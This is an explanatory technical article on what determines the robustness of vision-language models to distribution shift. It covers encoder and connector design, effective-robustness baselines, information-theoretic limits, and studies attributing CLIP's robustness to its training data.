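# Vision encoder or language model: what determines the robustness of vision-language models, and how language priors distort the measurement

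## The parts of a vision-language model and the kinds of shift it meets

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and a piece of text, usually a question, and generates text in reply. Developers usually build one by joining an existing vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors of numbers, to an existing language model, which generates text. VLMs now read documents, help interpret medical scans and steer robots, and in all these uses the images differ somewhat from those in the training data. A model is robust if its accuracy holds up despite these differences. It is hard to establish whether robustness comes from the encoder, the language model or the training that joins them, partly because a model can keep answering correctly for reasons that have little to do with the image.

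In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on a question from the MMStar benchmark. The correct answer is the difference between values shown in a picture. They blurred the picture in seven steps, until no object's outline could be distinguished, and the model answered correctly at every step. The values its explanations attributed to the picture changed as the blur increased, but each explanation still arrived at the correct difference. The robustness of the answer can therefore hardly come from reading the values.

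On RePOPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether a named object is in a photograph, accuracy fell from 92.7% on clear images to 56.8% at the strongest blur, where random guessing would give 50%. About half of the answers never changed at any blur level, and 93.3% of those were correct. Because an answer that never changes was right or wrong from the start, 93.3% is the accuracy of those answers on the clear images and doesn't show that the models cope well with blur. Zhou and colleagues warn about this selection effect. The figures would also fit a model that answered "no" whenever the picture was unreadable. On a balanced set, such a model would keep about half of its answers, and those would be about as accurate as before. Over all twelve benchmarks in the study, with 42,078 questions, three models scored 34% to 37% at the strongest blur and 34% to 38% with no image, so on average the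 blurred image helped very little.

*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) gives three possible explanations for why a score holds up when visual detail is lost. The image features may be redundant, so that what remains is enough, the question may need only a coarse impression of the scene, or the model may get the answer from regularities of language. Only the first two involve vision, and distinguishing them from the third requires knowing how the model gets from the pixels to the answer.

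### From image to answer

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model that has the simplest design and is a good example to follow. The numbers below are for its successor, LLaVA-1.5, from *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). Suppose the image is a photograph of an ostrich and the question is "How many legs does this animal have?"

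The software resizes the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. That makes 24 patches along each side and 576 in all, each consisting of 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels, three colour values per pixel). The vision encoder maps every patch to a vector, adds information about its position, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention replaces each patch's vector with a mixture that draws on all the other patches, weighted by how relevant they are to it. The encoder outputs 576 vectors, one per patch, as *Imp* (2024) also notes in its description of LLaVA-1.5. The vector for the ostrich's feet now also carries information about the body and the background.

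This mixing makes one popular experiment harder to interpret. Lan and colleagues deleted a random 75% of the image vectors before they reached the language model, and two models, Qwen3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, lost only about 3% on POPE, the benchmark that RePOPE corrects. The remaining quarter may well contain much of what was in the deleted patches, as Lan and colleagues note in a footnote, so the small loss doesn't show that the models hardly use the image. With no image at all, the models in their study fell to near chance. Their later tests damage the pixels themselves, which avoids this particular problem.

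Next comes the connector. In the first LLaVA it was a single matrix $W$:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v),$$

where $X_v$ is the image, $g$ the encoder and $Z_v$ the encoder's features. LLaVA-1.5 has a small two-layer network in place of $W$. Either way, each output vector in $H_v$ has the same length as the vectors by which the language model represents words, so the language model can process it as if it were one more word. These vectors are the image tokens. The connector can lose information about the image, but it has no way of adding any.

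The language model receives the image tokens and the tokens of the question as one sequence, and generates the answer one token at a time. If $X_q$ is the question and $x_1, \dots, x_L$ are the tokens of the answer, the model assigns the answer the probability

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L \mid X_v, X_q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid X_v, X_q, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

Training raises this probability for the correct answers. The image appears in every factor, but the probabilities need not depend on it. For example, a language model trained on enough text can answer "two" when asked how many legs an animal has, given only a slight hint that it is an ostrich.

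The order of the tokens also affects how the model uses the image. Most models place the image before the question, and each token in a language model can draw only on tokens that precede it. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) explain in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* that the question's tokens can therefore retrieve information from the image tokens, while the image tokens are the same whatever the question is. In this arrangement, the question can influence which visual information the model uses but not how the encoder processes the image.

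Newer models keep the three parts but change the details. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a connector (the "merger") that compresses each two-by-two block of features into one token, which would leave 144 tokens for the ostrich instead of 576. The model also feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model, so the two parts are less clearly separated than in LLaVA. Some developers drop the separate encoder altogether, so the question of encoder against language model can't be posed in this form for their models. Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, call these models "native" and describe them as still speculative.

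### The CLIP-type model

The encoder in LLaVA is one half of an older system, CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million images with their captions from the internet. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, and each outputs a single vector. Training takes a batch of $N$ matching pairs and computes a score $s_{ij}$ for every combination of image $i$ and caption $j$: the cosine similarity of their vectors, times a learned scale. It then minimises

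$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The first term measures how well the model picks the right caption for each image from all the captions in the batch, and the second measures how well it picks the right image for each caption from all the images. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong captions.

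A CLIP-type model classifies a photograph by encoding each candidate label as text ("a photo of an ostrich", "a photo of a crane") and choosing the label whose vector is most similar to the image's vector. It generates no text and receives no question whose wording could give away the answer. If its accuracy on a fixed set of labels drops because the images have changed, the cause is how the image encoder places those images relative to the labels. In a VLM, the same drop could arise in the encoder, the connector or the language model, and the lack of a drop is equally ambiguous. Results on CLIP-type models are therefore much easier to interpret, but they do not automatically carry over to a VLM with the same encoder. LLaVA, for example, uses the encoder's grid of patch features instead of the single summary vector.

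### Training stages

Developers train the parts at different times, and which parts they hold fixed ("frozen") at each stage limits what that stage can change.

| Stage | Training data | Parts in training | Parts usually frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder pretraining | Images, often with captions | Vision encoder | None; the language model plays no role yet |
| Text pretraining | Text | Language model | None; the encoder plays no role yet |
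| Alignment | Images with captions | Connector | Encoder and language model |
| Instruction tuning | Images with questions and answers | Connector and language model, in many recipes the encoder too | In LLaVA, the encoder |
| Reinforcement learning | Questions for which a rule or model can score the answer | Language model, sometimes more | Often encoder and connector |

The first LLaVA's alignment stage trained only the matrix $W$, using 595,000 image-caption pairs. Instruction tuning then trained $W$ and the language model on 158,000 examples. The encoder stayed frozen in both stages. LLaVA-1.5 used 558,000 examples for alignment and 665,000 for instruction tuning. These datasets are much smaller than CLIP's 400 million pairs, which gives some reason to expect that the encoder acquired whatever robustness it has before it became part of a VLM.

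That expectation is weaker for current models. Shapourian and colleagues describe updating all parameters during instruction tuning as the general recipe. Qwen3-VL's training updates only the connector at first, on about 67 billion tokens, and then all three parts together on more than 2 trillion. *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a stage in which the encoder and connector are trained while the language model is still frozen. Training changes the encoder in such models, but not necessarily for the better. Liu, Kamath and colleagues compared features from LLaVA-OneVision's original encoder, a CLIP-type encoder named SigLIP, with features from the finished model, which uses a fine-tuned copy of that encoder. The original did better on all six of their tests of segmenting images and matching points between them. However, they took the finished model's features after the connector,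 so some of the loss may have occurred there.

In reinforcement learning, typically the last stage of training, the model generates several answers to a question, a rule scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *Read Before You Use* (2026) uses this stage to train small add-on matrices inside the language model of Qwen3-VL, and freezes the encoder and connector to preserve the visual representations and save computation. Zhou and colleagues also put their add-on matrices in the language model when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with reinforcement learning. If accuracy on altered images improves after training with a frozen encoder, the improvement cannot come from the encoder's features, which have not changed.

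### Four kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or first scored on and the data it is later tested on. The term covers several kinds of shift, and a model can handle one kind but fail on another.

A natural shift arises when the images come from a different source but nobody has tampered with them: new photographs, sketches, paintings. Most of the evidence concerns ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 labelled classes, and five alternative test sets for it:

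- ImageNetV2 contains new photographs, which its makers collected by following the original ImageNet procedure a second time.
- ImageNet-R contains renditions of 200 of the classes, such as paintings, cartoons and toys.
- ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that its makers selected because a standard ImageNet classifier got them wrong.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings of the 1,000 classes.
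- ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions, from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

ImageNet-A was built to be hard for models that resemble the classifier its makers used, so a low score on it partly reflects how the images were selected. Still, classifiers trained only on ImageNet typically lose more than half of their accuracy on the shifted sets, according to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023). Models that are more accurate on ImageNet are usually also more accurate on shifted data, so researchers compare models by effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what a baseline trend predicts.

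A corruption is damage to an existing image, such as noise, blur, or simulated fog and snow. Its strength is conveniently adjustable, but what counts as a good result depends on that strength. Removing colour lowered the scores of the three models Zhou and colleagues tested by 3 to 4.5 percentage points, and most of the questions presumably remained answerable. At the strongest blur, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 68.1% to 34.1%. Blur that strong removes most of the evidence, and the right answer to many questions would be that the image is unreadable, so an unchanged score would be more a reason for suspicion than a sign of robustness.

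An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixels, often too small for a person to notice, computed to make a particular model fail.

The last kind of shift changes how often each answer goes with each question, and it need not change how the images look. If nearly all the bananas in training are yellow and most of those in the test are green, "yellow" stops being a good guess for a banana's color. VQA-CP is a rearranged version of a common question-answering dataset, designed so that the frequent answers to each type of question differ between training and test.

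The difference between this shift and the others is easy to state exactly. Write the joint probability of an image $v$, a question $q$ and an answer $a$ as

$$p(v,q,a) = p(q)\;p(a\mid q)\;p(v\mid q,a).$$

Natural shifts and corruptions mostly change the last factor, which is what the image looks like given the question and its answer. VQA-CP changes the middle one. A program that ignores the image and always gives the most frequent answer to the question has an accuracy that depends only on the first two factors. Blur, fog or sketching would not lower that accuracy, so the program would appear to be the most robust model in the comparison. A change in the middle factor would lower its accuracy and show that it is not robust.

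Real models lie somewhere between this program and one that relies on the image alone. A language prior is an expectation about the answer that comes from the question's wording or from learned associations rather than from the image. Given a photograph of a banana recoloured purple, a model with a strong language prior answers that the banana is yellow. The effect seems to be modest for colours. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, showed six models objects in the wrong colour and asked for the colour either of the object by name, such as "the banana", or of "the object". Naming the object lowered the probability that the models reported the colour in the picture by 0.04 to 0.09, but they still reported it for 64% to 79% of the undegraded images.

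## Effective robustness and what it means for one part to determine it

The most obvious way to measure robustness is to subtract a model's accuracy on shifted images from its accuracy on ordinary ones. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, while the original CLIP models lose about 6. But the size of the drop also depends on how accurate the model is on ordinary images, so a smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean a more robust model.

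Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The model that started at 90% is still slightly ahead on the shifted images, but it has lost 14 points against 5, so a ranking by shifted accuracy and a ranking by drop disagree. Their solution is to compare each model with what ordinary models of the same accuracy achieve. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is

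$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{ref}}(f)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{ref}}$ is accuracy on a reference test set, usually ImageNet's own, and $\beta$ is a baseline function that predicts shifted accuracy from reference accuracy. Taori and colleagues fitted $\beta$ to 78 classifiers whose developers had trained them on ImageNet without any technique for robustness, then applied it to a collection of 204 models. Most had an effective robustness near zero on natural shifts. One of the better ones, a Google model trained with 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 where the baseline predicted 8.6, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points.

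A model can also get a positive $\rho$ by doing worse on the reference set, so a positive value is not always an improvement. Taori and colleagues found this in models trained to withstand adversarial perturbations. On a test that takes the worst prediction among nearly identical video frames, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But those with a comparable ordinary version were on average 8.5 points less accurate than that version on the shifted frames. Taori and colleagues call this second comparison relative robustness, and they want an intervention to improve both effective and relative robustness.

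### Why models fall on a line

Effective robustness is useful only if reference accuracy predicts shifted accuracy well, which it often does. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested over 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. For 219 ImageNet models, a straight-line fit to reference accuracy accounted for 99.6% of the variance in accuracy on ImageNetV2. More training data of the same kind, longer training or a different architecture typically moved a model along the line rather than above it.

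The line is straight only after a change of scale. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The probit $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses this, so it maps 50% to 0, about 84% to 1 and about 98% to 2. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a percentage point is harder to gain. (Taori and colleagues used the logit, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which has nearly the same shape.)

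Take an invented baseline with slope 1 and intercept −0.5:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\beta(x)) = \Phi^{-1}(x) - 0.5.$$

A model with 80% reference accuracy has a probit of 0.842. Subtracting 0.5 gives 0.342, so its predicted accuracy on the shifted images is $\Phi(0.342)$, or about 63.4%. If the model scores 72% on those images, its effective robustness is about 8.6 points, even though it has lost 8 points of accuracy.

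The same baseline predicts a drop of 19 points for a model that starts at 50%, 17 points at 80%, 12 at 90% and 8 at 95%. Models with exactly these drops all have an effective robustness of zero, but comparing raw drops would rank the most accurate one as the most robust. In Taori and colleagues' example, the model that fell from 80% to 75% would be 11.6 points above this baseline, and the one that fell from 90% to 76% would be 2.3 points below it.

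Why there should be a line at all is less clear. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), the paper that introduced ImageNetV2, contains a simple model that would produce one. Suppose each image has a difficulty $t$, each classifier has a skill $s$, and the classifier is right with probability $\Phi(s-t)$. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the classifier's accuracy on that set is

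$$\mathrm{Acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

Writing this for both test sets and eliminating $s$ gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shift}}) = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{ref}}^2+1}{\sigma_{\text{shift}}^2+1}}\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{ref}}) + \frac{\mu_{\text{ref}}-\mu_{\text{shift}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{shift}}^2+1}}.$$

In the invented example, a slope of 1 would mean that difficulty varies equally in both sets, and a negative intercept would mean that the shifted images are harder on average. The paper presents this as an illustration and states that it is not the true explanation. Still, the example shows the crucial assumption that one number describes a classifier's skill on both sets. A model above the line has some ability that helps with the shifted images in particular.

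Miller and colleagues prove a related result for two classes of points in a high-dimensional space, where the shift rescales the classes and moves them in a random direction. Linear classifiers fall close to a line if their training was independent of that direction. Pretraining on other data can break this condition, because the data may contain information about the shift. The hundreds of millions of web images used to train a CLIP-type encoder probably include many drawings and odd camera angles, so it would not be surprising if the encoder fell above a line fitted to ImageNet classifiers.

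Some shifts produce no useful line. When Miller and colleagues tested models on tissue images from a new hospital, those with 95% reference accuracy scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even make the correlation negative. Taori and colleagues found that the line for ImageNet-A has a kink at the accuracy of the classifier its makers used to select the images. Weaker models score near chance, and above the kink each extra point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. In such cases, values of $\rho$ calculated from a single straight baseline would mean very little.

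### Choosing the baseline

Even where the lines are tight, effective robustness depends on the choice of reference set and of the models that define $\beta$. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) show this in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. With ImageNet as the reference set, the YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models' line for ImageNetV2. When the reference set came from YFCC instead, the ImageNet models were mostly above the YFCC models' line. Each group looked robust when the reference images were unlike its own training data, because its reference accuracy was then lower and so was the accuracy predicted for it under shift.

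Shi and colleagues propose predicting shifted accuracy from two reference accuracies at once, one for each training distribution. The baseline then becomes a plane:

$$\Phi_L^{-1}(\beta(x,y)) = w_x\,\Phi_L^{-1}(x) + w_y\,\Phi_L^{-1}(y) + b,$$

with $\Phi_L^{-1}$ for the logit. For CLIP models that they trained on LAION, another collection of web images with captions, average effective robustness over four shifts went from 5.96 points to zero. Larger LAION models, which had played no part in the fit, went from 22.6 points to 1.3 on average, though 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R. I wouldn't read this as a refutation of the earlier gains.

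The LAION models are better at sketches than ImageNet classifiers with the same ImageNet accuracy. The plane shows that their accuracy on LAION-like photographs already predicts this advantage.

The method requires knowing what every model was trained on. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it is not directly applicable to models with private training data, which excludes many VLMs. A VLM also has no obvious reference set, because its encoder, language model and instruction tuning all used different data. *VLM Robustness*, a set of working notes on more than 60 VLMs, uses ImageNet. This is defensible as long as $\rho$ is used to compare models and not to describe one model alone. If two models have the same reference accuracy, the baseline cancels out, and the difference in their effective robustness is the difference in their shifted accuracy.

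Multiple-choice questions can also make guessing look robust. The notes turn ImageNet into questions with five options, so a model that guesses scores 20% on both test sets. The invented baseline would predict 9% for it under shift, which gives it an effective robustness of 11 points. A real trend line has to bend towards the point where both accuracies are 20%. Using $(\mathrm{Acc}-0.2)/0.8$ before taking the probit corrects for guessing, but the correction is too small for a VLM that can rule out some options from the text alone, because its floor is higher than 20%.

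Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, also warn against extending a line from weak models to strong ones when the training method differs. Many controlled experiments are limited to weak models, so the warning applies to much of the evidence.

### Three meanings of "determines"

The claim that the vision encoder determines effective robustness could mean that the encoder sets a limit, because the rest of the model cannot recover information the encoder discards. It could also mean that swapping the encoder explains most of the difference in robustness between models. Or it could mean that the encoder is the current bottleneck, so that improving it alone would help more than improving any other part alone. These claims need different evidence, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

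The claim about a limit has an argument behind it that requires no experiment. Let $v$ be the image, $q$ the question, $z$ the encoder's features and $a$ the model's answer. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The premises are:

1. The rest of the model receives the image only through $z$.
2. Given $z$ and $q$, nothing else that affects the answer depends on the image. The weights are fixed, and any randomness in generating the text is independent of $v$.
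3. The comparison holds the question fixed, because a question such as "What colour is the banana?" is itself informative about the image.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that $I(v;a\mid z,q)=0$: for someone who knows the features and the question, the answer adds nothing about the image. The information that $z$ and $a$ jointly carry about $v$ can be split in two ways,

$$I(v;z\mid q)+I(v;a\mid z,q) \;=\; I(v;a\mid q)+I(v;z\mid a,q).$$

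The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right cannot be negative, so

$$I(v;a\mid q)\le I(v;z\mid q).$$

If an encoder gives images of a two-legged and a three-legged ostrich exactly the same features, the data-processing inequality implies that every language model will produce the same distribution of answers for both.

The premises need to be checked in each case. In Qwen3-VL, $z$ has to include the features from all three depths of the encoder. *MIRL* (2026) applies the inequality by analogy to the description of the image that a model writes before it reasons, and treats that description as a bound on what the answer can contain. In a standard VLM, premise 1 fails here because the image tokens are still available when the model generates its answer. The connector does satisfy the premises, so it can set its own limit. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues,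 2025) found that 40% to 60% of an image's nearest neighbours changed when its features passed through the connector. That alone does not prove that information was lost, because a reversible transformation can also change which images are neighbours, but the paper also found that models performed poorly where the original features were hard to reconstruct.

Vision encoders seem to discard a lot of image structure. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) compares how much of this structure can be recovered from different models' internal states. Qwen3-VL and InternVL scored far below two models without a separate encoder, although InternVL uses at least as many numbers per image. Whether the lost structure matters depends on the question the model is asked.

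### What the limit leaves open

The main objection to the argument is that it limits information about the image and not accuracy. A language prior can supply the right answer when the features can't. The best accuracy that any language model could reach with features $z$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a\, p(a\mid z,q)\right],$$

where $p$ is the true probability that $a$ is correct. An encoder that outputs the same vector for every image reduces this to $\mathbb{E}[\max_a p(a\mid q)]$, which can still be high. If 95 of 100 ostriches in a test have two visible legs, a model that always answers "two" scores 95% with no visual information whatever.

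A version of the inequality also applies to accuracy. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove that processing the input cannot lower the error of an optimal classifier with two classes, and *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) makes the same point for image features. This limit may not hold for real language models, which are not optimal. Turgeman and Tirer also study a simple classifier that approaches the optimum as its training data grow, and prove that with any finite amount of data, some processing of the input improves its accuracy.

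*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) explains how this is possible with the example of encryption. An encrypted message contains as much information as the plain text for a reader with unlimited computing power, and almost none for anyone else. Decryption adds no information in the sense of the inequality, but it makes the information usable. Similarly, a new encoder can improve a VLM without preserving more of the image if it puts what it preserves into a form the language model can use. In that case, the old encoder was responsible for the errors but had not set a limit.

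### Two encoders and two language models

The other two meanings are easiest to tell apart with an invented example. It pairs each of encoders A and B with each of language models 1 and 2, and all four VLMs have 80% reference accuracy. The earlier baseline predicts 63.4% accuracy under shift for each. The table gives two possible sets of results.

| VLM | Shifted accuracy, separate effects | Shifted accuracy, interaction |
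|---|---|---|
| Encoder A, language model 1 | 64% | 64% |
| Encoder A, language model 2 | 65% | 64% |
| Encoder B, language model 1 | 71% | 64% |
| Encoder B, language model 2 | 72% | 72% |

When the two parts have separate effects, encoder B adds 7 points with either language model, and language model 2 adds 1 point with either encoder. The encoder accounts for 98% of the variance among the four scores. It is also the bottleneck for a developer who has encoder A and language model 1. But a developer who has encoder B and language model 1 can gain only 1 more point from the parts in the table, by switching to language model 2. So the encoder can account for nearly all the differences between models without being the bottleneck in the best ones.

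The 98% also depends on which parts the researcher chose. If language models 1 and 2 are closely related, swapping them will change little. Adding a much weaker third one might raise the language model's share of the variance considerably. If all the models in a comparison use the same encoder, the encoder explains none of the variance, though it may well limit every model's robustness.

With interaction, encoder B helps only when paired with language model 2, perhaps because it preserves fine detail that language model 1 cannot use. Replacing either encoder A or language model 1 alone gains nothing, but replacing both gains 8 points. An analysis of variance assigns a third of the variance each to the encoder, the language model and their interaction, but these are not fixed shares of the 8-point gain. Once either part has been replaced, the other is the bottleneck.

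Neither column can establish a limit. Encoder A never gets above 65%, but a third language model might do better with the same features. Researchers therefore also look inside the models. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses probes, small classifiers trained on internal features, to test whether the positions of points in a chart can be read at each stage. If they can be read in the encoder but not later, as was partly the case in that study, the encoder has not discarded them. A failed probe on the encoder is weaker evidence that the encoder has discarded them, because a different probe might have succeeded.

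Interactions also occur in practice. Feuer and colleagues compared CLIP's contrastive training with ordinary classification training that took its labels from the captions. Classification training sometimes produced the more robust models on LAION images but always produced the less robust ones on YFCC images, so which method was more robust depended on the data. A VLM experiment that swaps encoders but keeps a single language model can miss this kind of interaction. In the interaction column, researchers would find that encoder B is worth either nothing or 8 points, depending on which language model they used.

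## Where the robustness of CLIP-type vision encoders comes from

When OpenAI published CLIP in 2021, its models lay well above the line that ImageNet classifiers follow. They were ahead even on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, where, according to Fang and colleagues, years of research on training techniques had brought no improvement. Language seemed a natural explanation, because CLIP had learned from captions instead of class labels. A caption such as "a cartoon of an ostrich on a mug" contains more information than the label "ostrich", and an encoder trained to match images to such captions might learn to recognise ostriches in a more general way.

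But CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several respects at once. Fang and colleagues set out to test five possible causes of its robustness:

- the size of the training set (400 million images)
- the training distribution, meaning what kinds of images the set contains
- language supervision during training
- language at test time, in prompts such as "a photo of an ostrich"
- the contrastive loss, which rewards the model for matching each image with its own caption

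The size of the training set was the easiest explanation for CLIP's robustness to rule out, because Taori, Miller and their colleagues had already found that more data of the same kind does not raise effective robustness.

### The same images with and without captions

Isolating the effect of language requires images with both captions and class labels. Fang and colleagues built such a dataset, ImageNet-Captions, by recovering the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. For 94% of the images, this text contains the name of the correct class. The researchers then trained a small CLIP model on the images and captions, and an ordinary classifier with the same type of image encoder on the images and labels.

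The classifier reached 48.7% accuracy on ImageNet and the CLIP model 31.5%, so the fair comparison is with classifiers trained on fewer images whose accuracy is similar to the CLIP model's. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of the images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
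| Captions, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 40% of the images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

Interpolating between the two classifiers' scores estimates how a classifier with 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet would do on the other test sets. The CLIP model scores 1.0 to 1.4 points below these estimates on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and about 2 points above on ObjectNet. Captions may therefore have helped a little with unusual angles and backgrounds, but these results show no sign of the original CLIP's large, consistent advantage.

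Half a million captions may be too few for language to have an effect, so Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with an untrained image encoder and the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions. With the text encoder frozen, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 31.5% to 38.3%, but effective robustness did not improve.

They also ran the reverse test, starting with images on which CLIP training does produce robust models, 14.8 million photographs from YFCC, and removing most of the language. They first trained an encoder with SimCLR, a method that uses no text, to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same photograph and different vectors to different photographs. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million images whose caption matched exactly one class, and fine-tuned the encoder on them as an ordinary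 classifier. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Both models kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy under shift.

The remaining possible causes were the prompts and the loss function. In over a hundred experiments with different prompts for a trained CLIP model, some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy on ImageNet. Mixing the model's predictions with random guesses had the same effect. Several image-only methods trained on ImageNet with contrastive or related losses had little or no effective robustness. The masked autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of an image, was more robust than the other image-only methods, for reasons Fang and colleagues leave open, but it was still much less robust than CLIP.

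They conclude that the training distribution accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. On this view, language helps indirectly, because caption supervision makes it practical to train on hundreds of millions of varied web images that already have captions but that nobody would have labelled by hand.

The experiments show that captions and a contrastive loss are not enough to produce CLIP's robustness when the images come from ImageNet. The evidence for what explains the remaining difference is weaker. Fang and colleagues attribute it to the greater diversity of web images, but YFCC and ImageNet differ in many ways, and no experiment varied diversity alone. The "language-free" classifier also depended on captions for its labels.

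### When captions helped

Feuer, Joshi and Hegde appear to disagree, since the title of their paper attributes robustness to caption supervision. They built CaptionNet, a collection of four datasets for 100 of the ImageNet classes, to extend their comparison of CLIP's loss with classification on caption-derived labels to higher accuracy. They then trained models with the same type of image encoder on various combinations of the datasets.

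Captions were most useful where reliable labels were missing. On 454,000 LAION images with no human labels, a classifier learned nothing, while a model trained with CLIP's loss reached 40.2% accuracy on the reference images and 24.4% under shift. Feuer and colleagues also added millions of YFCC images, mostly of objects outside the 100 classes, to a set of 124,000 labelled ImageNet images. The CLIP model's reference accuracy rose from 57.4% to 69.8%, and its accuracy under shift rose from 21.7% to 32.7%. The classifier's reference accuracy fell from 80.1% to 55.3%, and its accuracy under shift fell from 33.3% to 17.9%.

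With good labels, the classifier instead outperformed the CLIP model. Trained on 713,000 images, most with labels derived from captions and the rest labelled by people, the classifier scored 83.3% on the reference images and 54.6% under shift, compared with 53.0% and 29.6% for the CLIP model. Much of the difference under shift probably reflects the difference in reference accuracy.

The wording of captions also seems to matter, though its effect on robustness is less clear. When Feuer and colleagues removed every word from the training captions except class names and the words of the prompt, the CLIP model's accuracy fell by 9.8 points on the reference images and 4.0 points under shift. The model kept about 37% of its reference accuracy under shift, compared with 38% before, so the removed words had improved accuracy but hardly changed robustness relative to accuracy. Better captions, some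 from people and some from a captioning model, improved results where the original captions were poor but made no difference on ImageNet images.

The two papers agree on the main point. Feuer and colleagues write that caption supervision works "primarily" by "indirect means", because captions determine which images enter the training set and what labels they get. The effect of this selection can be strong. In one of their comparisons, a CLIP model trained on 2 million random YFCC images scored 11.9% on ImageNet and 5.4% on average under shift. A model trained on 2.2 million YFCC images whose captions matched a carefully chosen list of class names scored 16.7% and 10.8%. Accuracy under shift doubled, although both models used the same image source and training loss.

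Part of the remaining disagreement comes from what each paper measures. Fang and colleagues test whether a model lies above the trend, while Feuer and colleagues mainly report average accuracy under shift, which also rises when a model becomes more accurate overall.

Results on YFCC conflict, however. Fang and colleagues found a classifier about as robust as CLIP there, while Feuer and colleagues found classifiers always less robust. Fang and colleagues first trained their encoder without labels on all 14.8 million images, whereas matching labels to captions discards most of the images. This probably explains only some of the difference, because when both kinds of training used the same 2.2 million matched images, the CLIP model was still more accurate under shift (10.8% to 8.4%), with only a small lead on ImageNet (16.7% to 15.1%). The training loss therefore seems to have some effect of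 its own, at least on noisy data and at low accuracy.

### Different data, different robustness

The effect of the training images is easier to see when the loss stays the same. Feuer and colleagues compared two CLIP models, one trained on about 15 million YFCC images and the other on about 14 million LAION images. They had nearly equal reference accuracy on the 100 classes (75.1% and 74.1%), but under distribution shift the YFCC model scored 42.7% and the LAION model 52.3%.

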